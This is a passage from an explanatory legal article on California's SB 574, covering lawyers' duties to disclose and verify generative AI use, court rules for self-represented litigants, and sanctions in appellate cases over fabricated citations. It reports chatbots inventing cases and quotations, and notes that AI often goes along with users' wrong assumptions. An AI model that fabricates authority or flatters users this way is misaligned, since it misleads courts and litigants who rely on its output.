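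Until then, a lawyer who files an ordinary complaint in Santa Clara or San Francisco has no general duty to disclose using AI, though an individual judge's orders might require it. About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed in Santa Clara in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, which means many lawyers there will soon have AI use to disclose. The statute gives them little guidance on how to disclose it.

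### The duties in section 6068.1

Disclosure is one of several duties in section 6068.1, which SB 574 adds to the Business and Professions Code. The section belongs to the State Bar Act, the law on licensing and regulating lawyers. GovBuddy reproduces the enacted text.

The section first forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", but it does not define delegation or the practice of law. The section clearly allows some use of AI, because the rest of it regulates lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law".

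Lawyers also may not enter confidential or personal information into an AI system unless access is limited to themselves and to people they have authorized who have a duty to keep it confidential. Personal information includes birth dates, medical and financial details, and the addresses and phone numbers of parties and witnesses. An earlier version of the bill applied only to "public" AI systems. *California's SB 574*, an analysis of that version by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, pointed out that the bill did not explicitly govern "private" or "closed" tools. Under the final text, a lawyer has to find out who can see what she enters, even if the vendor calls its product "private."

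The third duty is to take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces and to correct any errors in material the lawyer uses. The duty covers facts as well as law. If a chatbot adds an allegation that a tenant "provided repeated written notice" when she only telephoned, her lawyer has to take reasonable steps to catch it.

A lawyer must disclose her use of AI "to the court for all documents submitted to the court". She need only consider disclosing it for content she provides to the public, such as an article on her firm's website.

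All of these duties depend on what counts as generative AI. The statute defines it as a system that "can generate" synthetic text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. In an August 2026 analysis, the Assembly Appropriations Committee noted that this definition depends on what a system can do, not how a lawyer uses it, and thought it would probably cover the AI features built into legal research platforms. A lawyer who has never opened ChatGPT could therefore have to disclose AI use if her research service summarized a case for her.

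### How disclosure became mandatory

SB 574 began in February 2025 as a minor change to a law on University of California contracting and became a housing bill that March, according to the versions in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database. On 5 January 2026, its author, Senator Tom Umberg, replaced the whole text with rules on AI.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the bill's January text borrowed heavily from Standard 10.80, the state judiciary's guidance for judges who use generative AI in deciding cases. The standard advises judges to consider whether to disclose AI use when they create content for the public, and the bill included the same provision for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reported on 28 January that lawyers "wouldn’t necessarily have to disclose" AI use. The Senate passed that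 version 39–0 the next day.

The bill's first mandatory rule on disclosure with court papers applied to judges. Amendments of 22 June would have required judges to disclose whether anyone who researched or drafted a ruling had relied on generative AI, while lawyers still had only to consider disclosure. Amendments of 2 July removed the judges' duty, instead required the Judicial Council to revisit Standard 10.80, and made disclosure mandatory for lawyers.

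The published analyses do not explain why lawyers were given the duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), written for a hearing on 1 July, lists the amendments that Umberg had accepted. One removes the judges' duty, but none is described as imposing a duty on lawyers, unless that was among the "additional clarifying and conforming changes" mentioned at the end. A day earlier, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis had described the amendments still under discussion as apparently technical and not directly affecting legal professionals' obligations. Umberg told the privacy committee that the bill "just adds transparency to the use of artificial intelligence", according to a machine-generated transcript quoted by ComplexDiscovery.

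On 13 August, the Appropriations Committee amended the bill to remove a ban on using AI to discriminate unlawfully and a requirement to delete biased or offensive output, but it kept the disclosure duty. On 31 August, the Assembly passed the bill 75–0 and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 39–0.

The Assembly's floor analysis described the duty more narrowly than the enacted text does. According to its summary, lawyers would have to tell the court about AI use "if it is used to create content provided to the public". A lawyer who failed to disclose could cite that summary as evidence of what legislators thought they were passing. The argument looks weak, because the enacted text covers all documents submitted to the court and the Senate's floor analysis described it correctly.

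### What a San Jose lawyer would have to disclose

Suppose the tenant with the broken heater hires a San Jose lawyer in January 2027. The lawyer asks Claude for an outline of a complaint, writes the complaint herself, and then has Claude polish two paragraphs about the landlord's failure to make repairs.

The lawyer has to disclose that she used Claude to outline the complaint and polish two paragraphs. The statute sets no minimum amount of AI use, and polishing two paragraphs counts as using AI to assist in legal practice. The outline alone would probably require disclosure, even if none of Claude's wording ended up in the complaint, because the duty concerns the use of AI and not the origin of the text.

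A sentence such as "Counsel used generative AI in preparing this complaint" would probably satisfy the statute. She doesn't have to name Claude, identify the two paragraphs or attach her prompts. The judge therefore couldn't distinguish her complaint from one that Claude wrote entirely.

The statute doesn't prescribe a form or location for the disclosure. A lawyer could put it in a footnote, below her signature or in a separate notice. The Judicial Council could standardize this with a statewide rule, although SB 574 doesn't require it to. Rule 3.20 probably prevents a county from doing so with a local rule. SB 574 also doesn't authorize clerks to reject a complaint that lacks a disclosure, and a clerk would have no way of knowing that one was necessary.

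Section 6068.1 sets no fine for a lawyer who fails to disclose that she used AI. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm writing about an earlier version of the bill, noted that it imposed no independent penalties and relied on court sanctions and State Bar discipline. That remains true of the duties on lawyers, but court sanctions may not work well for a missing disclosure. Section 128.7 allows sanctions for violations of its own certification and citation requirements, and the disclosure duty is in a different code. A judge might find another basis for a penalty, but State Bar discipline seems the more natural remedy, though the State Bar would first have to learn that the lawyer had used AI. Denying it to a judge who asked would be more serious, because lawyers already have a duty not to mislead judges with false statements.

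The lawyer's prompts could also expose her client's private information. A complaint about a broken heater needs the apartment's address and perhaps the tenant's medical history, if the cold made her asthma worse. The lawyer should not paste her interview notes into a consumer chatbot whose operator can read them. She could use a system with suitable access limits, or replace the personal details with placeholders and fill them in afterward.

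Small changes to the example make the answer less certain:

| Situation | Must the lawyer disclose? |
|---|---|
| Claude helped with the complaint but not with a later motion | For the complaint, yes. Read literally, "all documents" could include the motion, but a judge would probably limit the duty to documents that AI helped prepare. |
| A paralegal used ChatGPT and told the lawyer | Probably, since the paralegal was working for her. The text refers only to an attorney who uses AI. |
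| The client brought a chronology written by a chatbot, and the lawyer copied parts of it | Unclear. The client used the AI, but the lawyer used its output. |
| The lawyer ran an ordinary keyword search on a research platform that also has a chatbot | Unclear. The platform "can generate" text, but she did not ask it to. |
| She used Claude in December and filed in January | Probably, because the duty concerns documents submitted to the court and will be in force when she files. |
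| She filed in the federal court in San Jose | Unclear. ComplexDiscovery points out that the text does not define "the court". |

The paralegal's case would have been a little clearer under the January version, which required lawyers to verify AI material "prepared on their behalf by others". The July amendments removed that phrase. The profession's existing rules still require a lawyer to supervise her staff, so she could not safely avoid the duty to verify by having a paralegal do all the prompting.

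If the lawyer applies for an emergency order to restore the heat, both SB 574 and Santa Clara's local rule 10 will require her to disclose that Claude helped write the application. For an ordinary complaint, only SB 574 will require disclosure.

### Every citation needs a lawyer's personal check

SB 574 also adds a paragraph to section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure. No paper filed in court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" has not personally verified. The rule applies whether the citation came from Claude, a junior colleague or a brief that the firm filed ten years ago. A Daily Journal commentary on the bill's January version called the duty "nondelegable no matter who (or what) drafted the filing".

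The wording comes from *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an appeal in which a lawyer filed a brief full of invented quotations. The Court of Appeal wrote that the responsible attorney should have "personally read and verified" every citation. The bill used the same phrase until 13 August, when the Appropriations Committee's amendments removed "read".

It is unclear how much this changed. To verify a citation, a lawyer presumably must at least confirm that the case exists and that its name, volume and page are right, which she could do in a legal database without reading the opinion. To verify a quotation, she must look at the passage. It is less clear whether she must also check that the case supports her argument, although by signing the filing, she already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that her legal contentions have a basis in law. The Senate's analysis for the final vote still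 described the requirement as "personally read and verified".

The same amendments changed "the attorney responsible" to "an attorney responsible", which matters for Farella Braun + Martel's main objection. According to ComplexDiscovery, the firm argued in May that requiring personal verification would prevent the signing attorney from delegating citation checks to junior staff, and so could raise the price of legal services. For example, if a brief has 30 citations that take five hours to check, moving the work from an associate who bills $300 an hour to a partner who bills $800 would add $2,500. The word "an" suggests that several lawyers can be responsible for one paper, so an associate who helps prepare and submit the brief may be able to check the citations, though ComplexDiscovery thinks the objection still holds. If associates can do the checking, costs would rise mainly at firms that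 now leave it to paralegals. The added cost should be small for complaints, which cite few cases.

Section 128.7, including its citation paragraph, does not apply to discovery requests, responses, objections or motions, so an unverified citation in a motion to compel documents would not violate it. Section 6068.1 would still require the lawyer to take reasonable steps to verify the citation if AI supplied it, but not if a colleague supplied it from memory.

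The citation paragraph, unlike the disclosure duty, has a means of enforcement. It is in subdivision (b) of section 128.7, so a judge can punish a violation under that section's existing sanctions procedure, which includes a 21-day period for withdrawing or correcting the filing. The paragraph refers only to attorneys, which raises a separate question about people who represent themselves.

### The renumbering that may expose clients to fines

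Adding the citation paragraph had a side effect that lawmakers may not have intended. Section 128.7 currently protects represented parties from monetary sanctions for violating "paragraph (2) of subdivision (b)", the certification that the legal contentions have a basis in law. The reason is that a client who pays a lawyer to know the law should not be fined when the lawyer gets it wrong.

SB 574 combines all four of the signer's certifications into a new paragraph (1) and makes the citation requirement paragraph (2), but it doesn't change the cross-reference to paragraph (2) in the provision that protects clients. Read literally, that provision will therefore cover unverified citations instead of bad legal arguments.

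| Problem with the paper | Can a judge fine a represented client in 2026? | From 1 January 2027, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| A legal claim with no basis in law | No | Yes |
| A citation that no responsible attorney verified | No specific rule | No |
| A factual allegation with no support | Yes | Yes |
| An improper purpose, such as harassment | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the tenant's lawyer adds a cause of action that California law does not recognize. Today a judge could fine the lawyer for it but not the tenant. From January, a judge who applied the text literally could also fine the tenant if the tenant shared responsibility for the violation. The tenant would also gain protection against fines for unverified citations, but is unlikely to need it because only the lawyer has a duty to verify them.

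At least one legislative analyst noticed where the protection would apply, because the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis lists a ban on fining represented parties for unverified citations among the bill's effects. Neither that analysis nor the official digest at the top of the statute mentions that clients would lose their existing protection. The loss looks more like a drafting mistake than a decision to make clients pay for their lawyers' legal errors.

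Judges may disagree about what to do about it. They generally apply a statute as written when its words are clear, as they are here. But federal Rule 11, the model for section 128.7, still protects represented parties from fines for unwarranted legal contentions, and nothing in the bill's published history suggests that the Legislature meant to depart from it. A judge can avoid the question by fining only the lawyer, since sanctions are discretionary. The Legislature could fix the cross-reference in 2027 with a one-line amendment.

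### Is mandatory disclosure worthwhile?

The Legislature heard little debate on whether lawyers should tell courts that they used AI. The registered opponents were mostly groups concerned with arbitration, mediation and family law. The letters quoted in the legislative analyses concern issues such as the confidentiality of mediation and the privacy of personal data, and none discusses disclosure to courts. Legislators also could not draw on another state's experience with a similar law. A Bloomberg Law article reposted on the *In The News* page of Senator Thomas Umberg's office called the bill the first in the nation to set ethical requirements for lawyers and arbitrators who use generative AI.

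Umberg argued that the public should be able to see how people use AI in the courts. Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026) quotes him as calling AI "a helpful tool, but it's not infallible", so a human must be responsible for what it produces. This is a good reason to make lawyers check their work, but less of a reason to make them disclose how they did it, because the lawyer who signs a complaint is responsible for it whether or not she discloses that she used AI.

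A stronger argument for disclosure is that it helps readers decide what to check. A judge with ten motions to read could start with the citations in those written with AI's help. Lawyers who have to disclose AI use may also reread drafts they would otherwise have filed after a quick look. Researchers could compare disclosures with their detectors' results. If a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara continued to show signs of AI drafting but only one in twenty carried a disclosure, either many lawyers would be ignoring the law or the detector would be wrong.

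The main argument against requiring disclosure is that disclosures will become too common to be useful. The definition covers AI features in research software, there is no minimum amount of use, and the statute does not penalize lawyers for disclosing too much. A cautious firm could add the same sentence to every document it files. Judges would then learn nothing from the disclosures, but the courts would still have to process them, at a cost the Assembly Appropriations Committee described as unknown but potentially significant.

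Disclosure also tends to burden careful lawyers more than careless ones. A lawyer who had Claude polish two paragraphs and checked every word may worry that a judge will trust her complaint less, or that the landlord's lawyer will use the disclosure against her. Lawyers who file a chatbot's draft without reading it carefully are less likely to remember to disclose it. The citation paragraph avoids this problem because it applies to every citation, regardless of how the lawyer found it. It would also catch a case that a person misremembered.

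On balance, disclosure seems most useful for urgent applications, where Santa Clara's local rule already requires it, and less useful for ordinary complaints.

### Erin Fraser's objection to the ban on delegation

The best-known published criticism of the bill concerned its ban on delegating legal practice to AI. Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer who favors the use of AI, published it in an essay on the website Artificial Lawyer on 26 August, ComplexDiscovery reports. He argued that, unlike the rest of the law, the ban forbids delegation outright, when it could have required supervision. California courts have never settled what "the practice of law" includes, so the ban could cover research, drafting and communication with clients. If it did, he wrote, it could be "an existential threat" to legal services built around AI.

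Fraser is right that the boundary is vague, but his broadest reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of section 6068.1. The Legislature would not have told lawyers to verify and disclose AI output in court documents if it had meant to ban AI from drafting them. The San Jose lawyer is almost certainly safe, since she decided which claims to bring and wrote most of the complaint. The ban is a greater threat to a firm whose software interviews clients, chooses their claims and files their complaints while a lawyer reviews a small sample. Such a firm might be able to serve tenants who could not otherwise afford a lawyer, so uncertainty about the ban could leave some of them without legal help.

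He also questioned whether the Legislature should regulate this at all, since the courts admit and discipline lawyers. A lawyer facing discipline under section 6068.1 could raise that argument.

### The State Bar's guidance and proposed rules

The State Bar's guidance on generative AI helps show what supervision of AI might look like in practice. Its Board of Trustees approved a new version on 14 May 2026, replacing one from November 2023. According to ComplexDiscovery, the guidance tells lawyers to review all AI output, including citations, before it reaches a court. It also has a new section on AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little human direction. Under that section, lawyers should not let agents make substantive legal determinations, give advice or file pleadings without meaningful supervision. A court could use a similar test to distinguish assistance from delegation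 under SB 574, but the guidance is only advisory.

The State Bar is also considering changes to the Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider incorporating its AI guidance into those rules. A State Bar committee then proposed new comments on six rules, including those on competence, confidentiality, honesty toward courts and supervision. The public comment period ended on 4 May 2026. Comments on a rule explain how to follow it and are not themselves grounds for discipline, so the proposed ones would have less force than SB 574 even if the court adopted them.

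As of early September, the proposals still needed the Supreme Court's approval, according to Captain Compliance, the blog of a privacy software company. SB 574's duties will apply on 1 January whether or not the court approves the proposals.

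## What must people without lawyers do when AI helps them draft?

People without lawyers must check what the AI wrote before they sign it. They don't have to tell the court that they used AI, except in a few kinds of urgent request. SB 574 will not change this on 1 January 2027, because its disclosure duty applies only to attorneys. That duty excludes the group with the highest measured rate of AI drafting. In Santa Clara, 72% of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting.

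Suppose the tenant with the broken heater uses ChatGPT to write her complaint in January, and her landlord's lawyer uses it to write the answer, the formal response to the complaint. Only the lawyer has to disclose using AI, so a judge who compares the two documents might conclude that the tenant wrote hers without help.

### A citation rule that assumes there is a lawyer

SB 574's citation paragraph, as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" to verify every citation, but the tenant has no attorney. Read literally, the paragraph would forbid her to cite anything, even the housing statute she is suing under. Judges generally avoid interpretations with absurd results, so they are unlikely to adopt this one.

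The most natural reading is that the citation paragraph doesn't apply to people without lawyers. The paragraph just before it refers to "an attorney or unrepresented party", so the Legislature evidently knew how to include them and did not do so here. A judge could still treat a tenant without a lawyer as her own attorney and expect her to verify each citation personally.

The tenant still makes the ordinary certification under section 128.7, including that her claims have a basis in law. A claim that rests only on an invented case fails that test. But if ChatGPT correctly writes that California landlords must provide working heat and cites a nonexistent case as authority, existing law still supports the claim, so she has arguably certified nothing false. A lawyer who filed the same sentence would violate the citation paragraph.

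Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* may close this gap there, because filers must certify accuracy, which would cover a statement that a certain case exists. The rule also requires filers to disclose AI use in ex parte material, the only disclosure duty in either county that clearly applies to people without lawyers. For example, a woman who has ChatGPT help her describe her husband's threats in a request for a restraining order, which people often file on their own, must disclose that she used it.

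The certification under section 128.7 also applies after filing, because it covers "later advocating" a paper as well as signing it. If the tenant discovers in March that ChatGPT wrote "repeated written notice" when she had only telephoned, and then repeats the allegation at a hearing, she certifies it again, this time knowing it is false. She should correct the complaint instead.

Section 128.7 doesn't list the steps in a reasonable inquiry. In a sensible one, the tenant would compare each factual sentence with their messages, photographs and phone records, then look up each statute on the Legislature's free website. Santa Clara County Superior Court (2023) listed that site among its self-help center's useful links and noted that county libraries offer free internet access. Asking ChatGPT whether its own citations are real is a weak check. Cases are harder than statutes for a layperson to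 assess, but the tenant can usually leave them out.

### The judiciary's advice to court users

The state judiciary's guidance is fairly welcoming of AI. California Courts' *Using AI?* (2025), a handout dated September 2025, says AI may be able to help draft "letters, forms, or court papers." It also suggests using AI to fix grammar, explain legal terms, understand the steps in a case and prepare for a conversation with a lawyer. The California Courts of Appeal's web page *Using AI for Your Court Case?* contains nearly the same text. The page was online by 3 November 2025, when a blog post, SoCal Appellate's *Appellate AI Guidance* (2025), reproduced it.

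Users should double-check everything, ask the AI for sources and read those sources themselves. They should also make sure that any form or website is from California and from a trusted source, such as a court. The judiciary warns that AI may give wrong answers "even if it claims to be accurate", and that its advice may not fit the user's case.

All of this is advice. The handout sets no penalties, does not tell people to disclose AI use, and includes a disclaimer that it is for information only.

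Unlike the Courts of Appeal's page, the handout warns that AI translation can contain mistakes, especially in legal words. Someone who drafts in Vietnamese and files ChatGPT's English version is certifying a text she may not be able to read, so she needs a person who knows both languages to check it.

Both versions also tell people not to share personal or private information with AI. If the tenant told ChatGPT that she only telephoned her landlord, the landlord's lawyer would like to see that conversation. *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026) describes a ruling from 10 February 2026 in which Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that attorney-client privilege did not protect what a criminal defendant had typed into a consumer AI tool. One reason was that the provider's privacy policy allowed it to keep and share the material.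 The ruling does not bind California judges, and someone acting as her own lawyer might have a better argument for keeping her preparation private, but she would be unwise to assume that her chats are confidential.

Alameda County Law Library has a blunter handout, *AI Generated Court Document next steps* (2026), for people who already have an AI-written document. It warns that AI often goes along with a user's assumptions even when they are wrong, a danger the state's list omits. A tenant who asks "How much does my landlord owe me?" may get a figure even if the landlord owes her nothing. The library recommends seeing a lawyer, a self-help center or a law librarian in high-stakes cases, including those about housing.

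### San Mateo and Orange County

Two California courts have gone further than advice and addressed self-represented litigants by name. Both require verification, and neither requires disclosure.

San Mateo County Superior Court's *Court Policy on the Use of Generative AI for Court Filings*, issued in March 2025, covers everyone who files, "whether represented by counsel or not". Whoever submits an AI-assisted document must review it thoroughly and verify any case citations independently. A lawyer or self-represented litigant must then sign it. The policy cites section 128.7 as authority, so it mostly explains an existing duty. It also warns that failing to check citations may lead to sanctions, and advises against entering confidential information into AI tools.

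San Mateo County Superior Court later proposed a rule to give the policy more force. Under the rule, planned for 1 January 2026, lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI "must be familiar with and follow" expectations on the court's website (*Proposed Local Rules*, 2025). If adopted, the rule would let the court revise its expectations without waiting for the next January or July. But self-represented litigants would have to keep checking the page, and they could object that the court was changing its rules without the usual comment period.

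The Orange County order is stricter and covers fewer cases. Kimberly Knill, the presiding judge of the appellate division at Orange County Superior Court, signed it on 6 August 2026. That division hears appeals in misdemeanors, infractions and smaller civil cases, so the order doesn't apply to a new complaint. The order permits generative AI, but lawyers and self-represented parties must "personally confirm for themselves" the accuracy of any research they do with it. By signing, they certify that they have done so.

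The order then attributes the AI's errors to the signer and to every other lawyer or self-represented party listed on the filing. Suppose two roommates appeal an eviction together, and one of them has Claude write the brief. If Claude misquotes a case, the court will attribute the mistake to both roommates, including the one who never saw the draft. Section 128.7 requires only a reasonable inquiry, but the order makes no explicit exception for someone who checked carefully and missed an error. A judge could still consider that effort when deciding whether to impose a sanction.

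| Rule | Must a self-represented litigant verify AI output? | Must she disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 128.7 certification | Yes, through a reasonable inquiry | No |
| SB 574, from January 2027 | Probably not, since its new duties apply to attorneys | No |
| Santa Clara County Superior Court, rule 10 | Yes | Only in ex parte material |
| San Mateo County Superior Court, 2025 policy | Yes | No |
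| Orange County Superior Court, appellate division order | Yes, personally | No |

### Should everyone have to disclose?

The first argument for extending disclosure is that these filings burden the people who have to respond to them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026) describes self-represented filings that look polished, so defendants must pay someone to find out whether the authorities exist and support the claims. The article is written for companies' in-house lawyers and gives their side, but judges have complained too. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, several courts report that checking such filings takes time away from the case. Clumsy writing used to be a sign that a filing might have the law wrong. A chatbot removes the clumsiness but may leave the mistake, and disclosure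 would restore some of the warning.

Another argument is about fairness. From January, lawyers will have to disclose AI use, but people without lawyers' training, insurance or colleagues to catch their errors will not.

Disclosure may not tell a judge much, though. If she assumed that AI had helped with every self-represented complaint in Santa Clara, she would already be right about seven times in ten. Disclosure wouldn't save a landlord's lawyer much work either, because he has to check the authorities a tenant cites whether they came from a chatbot or a neighbor.

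A disclosure rule would still let people without lawyers use AI, but it could discourage them, and they often have no other help. A tenant who fears that a judge will dismiss her claim as chatbot output may write a worse complaint by hand, or give up. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling justice* (2026), Demetrios Karis, who teaches user experience design at Bentley University, argues against an outright ban. He compares withholding AI from self-represented litigants to withholding life-saving medicine over its side effects, and writes that "Doing nothing is not a neutral choice". The need for help is large. Bloomberg Government cites a 2025 index that ranked the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice, though that ranking doesn't show that chatbots meet the need.

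A disclosure rule could also hurt honest people. Many litigants would never hear of it, and others wouldn't know that it applied to them. If the tenant searches for "landlord won't fix heater" and copies a sentence from the AI summary above the results, she may not realize she has used AI. If she then didn't disclose it, she would break the rule even if every word of her complaint was true. Georgetown Law pointed out that AI detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, so someone who truthfully denied using AI could also face suspicion. That person would have no easy way to prove that they wrote the complaint themselves.

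Other states offer little guidance. Florida's 15th Judicial Circuit, a trial court in Palm Beach County, adopted an order on disclosing AI use, *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), that covered both lawyers and people without them. The court lists the order as vacated and gives no reason, so the listing is little evidence of whether disclosure worked.

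Connecticut requires anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a court document to independently verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence it produces. Sawicki (2026) reported the proposal in April in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*, and the state's judges adopted a rule in June with immediate effect. The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented filers, according to Mealey's in *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Penalties can include a nonsuit or default judgment, which means losing the case without a trial. Neither Mealey's nor Shattuck and colleagues mention a duty to disclose AI use.

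The citation paragraph in California's SB 574 covers every citation but binds only lawyers. Connecticut's rule applies to everyone who files, including people without lawyers, and is limited to what AI produced. Everyone who files in Connecticut also represents that they have reviewed the rule, though many people without lawyers probably have not.

For California, it seems better to extend a duty to verify to people without lawyers than a duty to disclose. The Legislature could add "or unrepresented party" to the citation paragraph, which would make clear that it covers them and require them only to check what they cite. The Judicial Council could also put a plain reminder beside the signature line on its fill-in complaint forms. Some self-represented plaintiffs would then see it when they certify the contents, without having to disclose how they wrote the complaint.

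### What the self-help centers offer

Courthouses throughout California have self-help centers, where attorneys provide information and education but not legal advice, according to California Courts' *Programs for Self-Represented Litigants*. An attorney there could explain to the tenant what a cause of action is but could not advise the tenant on which ones to bring. A chatbot will readily give that advice.

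San Francisco's center has built its own AI tool. San Francisco Superior Court's *Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco Announces Launch of PARTWAYS* (2026) introduced the free divorce guide on 23 July. PARTWAYS has a step-by-step roadmap and a chatbot trained on the center's self-help expertise. It works in English, Spanish and Chinese and requires no account. The court reports that legal experts spent more than a thousand hours helping to make it accurate. The court provides this tool but has no local rule on litigants' AI use. PARTWAYS covers only divorce, and it won't help someone draft the kind of civil complaint that the Stanford researchers examined.

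Santa Clara's self-help center does not appear to have published any guidance on AI as of early December 2026, but its staff could borrow from the National Center for State Courts' *How to talk to your court users about AI*. It encourages clerks, law librarians and self-help workers to welcome questions about AI and ask how the person is using it, while following their court's policy on legal advice. Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) explains that one group working on guidance turned to training staff because the same use of AI can be low-risk in one case and high-risk in another, and because the group struggled to give litigants examples without seeming to endorse a tool.

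The tenant may have trouble finding that kind of help for her lawsuit. San Francisco's center lists family law, protective orders, small claims, some evictions and probate among its subjects, but not ordinary civil suits. If she lived there and her claim was small enough, she could take it to small claims court and get the center's help. For a larger claim, she might have to rely on a law librarian and her own reading of the draft.

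## What happens when a filing cites cases that do not exist?

Nothing happens until an opponent or a judge looks up the cases. The person who signed the filing then usually has to explain it, and a lawyer may have to pay a fine and answer to the State Bar. In five published decisions from September 2025 to March 2026, the California Court of Appeal fined lawyers between $1,500 and $10,000 for relying on invented cases or quotations.

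All five lawyers had filed their papers in the appeals court. A superior court judge who finds a fabricated citation will often have to use section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a slower process that gives the signer a chance to avoid punishment.

### Twenty-one days to fix the filing

Suppose the landlord demurs to the tenant's complaint about the broken heater. The tenant responds with a brief that ChatGPT wrote, and it relies on a case that doesn't exist.

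The landlord's lawyer can ask for sanctions in a separate motion that describes what the tenant did wrong. He has to serve it on her and then wait 21 days before filing it. If she withdraws or corrects the brief in that time, he can't file the motion. The judge can also start the process with an order to show cause, which describes the apparent violation and tells the tenant to explain it. She again has 21 days to fix the brief. Calaveras County Superior Court's *Civil Law Motion Tentative Ruling* (2021) calls the sanctions statute "remedial, not punitive", since an offender can avoid sanctions by withdrawing the paper.

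Appeals courts strictly enforce the 21 days a party has to withdraw or correct a challenged filing. Li, a resort's former sous chef who was suing over his firing, filed a motion that the resort's operator considered frivolous. The operator served a sanctions motion, and 19 days later the trial judge denied Li's motion. The California Court of Appeal (2009) agreed that Li's motion should fail but reversed the sanctions because the early ruling had cut short his time to withdraw it. In another case, a trial judge frustrated by a slow lawsuit sanctioned the plaintiff's lawyer without waiting for a motion. The California Court of Appeal (2013) found several errors, including that the judge imposed sanctions even though the lawyer had asked to amend the pleading 17 days before the judge set an order to show cause. The 21 days start when that order is served.

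The waiting period works better for complaints than for briefs. A complaint stays on file for months, which leaves plenty of time to correct it. A brief opposing an ordinary civil motion is due only nine court days, or about two weeks, before the hearing. If the judge rules on the demurrer at the hearing, the tenant can no longer withdraw her brief, and a sanctions motion could fail for the same reason as in Li's case. To sanction her under section 128.7, the judge may have to postpone the ruling.

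The statute limits any penalty to what is enough to deter the offender, and others in a similar position, from doing the same thing. The judge can order the offender to pay the court or to do something else, such as attach copies of cases to future briefs. She can make the tenant pay the landlord's legal fees only if the landlord's lawyer brought the motion. When a lawyer is at fault, the lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility.

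Judges are under some pressure to use these powers. The law firm guide Tyson & Mendes' *Fight Frivolous Filings* quotes the statute's instruction that courts "vigorously use" their authority to deter misconduct. But because of the 21-day period, section 128.7 works better for removing fake cases from the file than for punishing the people who cited them.

Fabricated citations also turn up in discovery papers, which section 128.7 doesn't cover. CEB's *A California Law Firm Just Paid $31K in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in which experienced California litigators filed a brief on a privilege question that contained AI-generated falsehoods. A superior court judge who received such a brief with a motion to compel documents would need to rely on other authority, such as the sanctions in the discovery statutes. The judge can also order the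 lawyer to produce the cited case and, if the lawyer disobeys without good cause, impose a fine of up to $1,500 under a different section of the code.

### Appeals courts can move faster

The California Rules of Court require an appellate brief to support each point with argument and, if possible, with legal authority. A point that rests on an invented case has no authority behind it, so the brief violates this rule. Another rule lets the appeals court sanction a lawyer for any "unreasonable violation" of the rules, and it gives the lawyer no 21-day period to withdraw the brief. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), the California Court of Appeal issued its order to show cause on 16 October and held the hearing 19 days later.

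Appeals courts can also penalize a frivolous appeal, and they sometimes use section 128.7 itself. Whichever power the Court of Appeal uses, what it writes about lawyers' duties in a published opinion binds superior courts throughout the state. None of the five decisions came from Santa Clara or San Francisco, but judges in both counties must follow them unless another appellate decision conflicts.

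### What lawyers have to check, and the excuses that failed

The first of the five decisions was *Noland v. Land of the Free*, on 12 September 2025. An employee had lost her case on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and the court called her appeal unremarkable in most respects. Her lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs and hadn't checked its changes. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, according to a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), and the reply brief had many more fake citations.

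A California appellate court held that relying on fabricated authority made an appeal frivolous and violated the rule on supporting each point. It fined the lawyer $10,000. The law firm McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025) reports that the court also referred him to the State Bar and ordered that his client be served with the opinion. The service order was presumably meant to let her know what he had filed in her name.

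*People v. Alvarez* applied the same duty in a criminal case involving a smaller error. The defendant's lawyer, opposing a motion to dismiss the appeal, cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented two real ones. He admitted that he had failed to verify cases that AI gave him, and later asked to withdraw from the appeal. The court fined him $1,500 under section 128.7 and wrote that lawyers must check that each case exists and must not cite it for a proposition it doesn't contain.

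In *Shayan v. Shakib*, decided on 1 December 2025, the opposing law firm moved to strike an opening brief that contained fabricated quotations and misstated cases. The court didn't need to decide whether AI had produced them. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) quotes its holding that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief". *LA Atty Accused Of Using AI 'Hallucinations' Sanctioned* (Varona, 2025) reports that the lawyer had to pay $7,500 to the court. The court allowed a corrected brief, so the client didn't lose the appeal because of the errors.

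Fabricated citations are much easier to deal with than AI drafting in general, because a judge can look up a suspicious citation without an AI detector. If the case doesn't exist, whoever signed the filing is responsible, whatever the explanation.

Lawyers have still tried to explain such citations. In *Schlichter*, a lawyer cited four nonexistent cases in a petition and an opening brief. The court ordered him to supply copies of the cases from an official reporter. He sent four real cases with the same names but different volumes, pages and years, and later said under penalty of perjury that the errors were "entirely clerical in nature". He said they resulted from a breakdown in his checking on vLex, a legal database.

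The judges didn't believe him, and their reasons would be useful to any trial judge in the same position:

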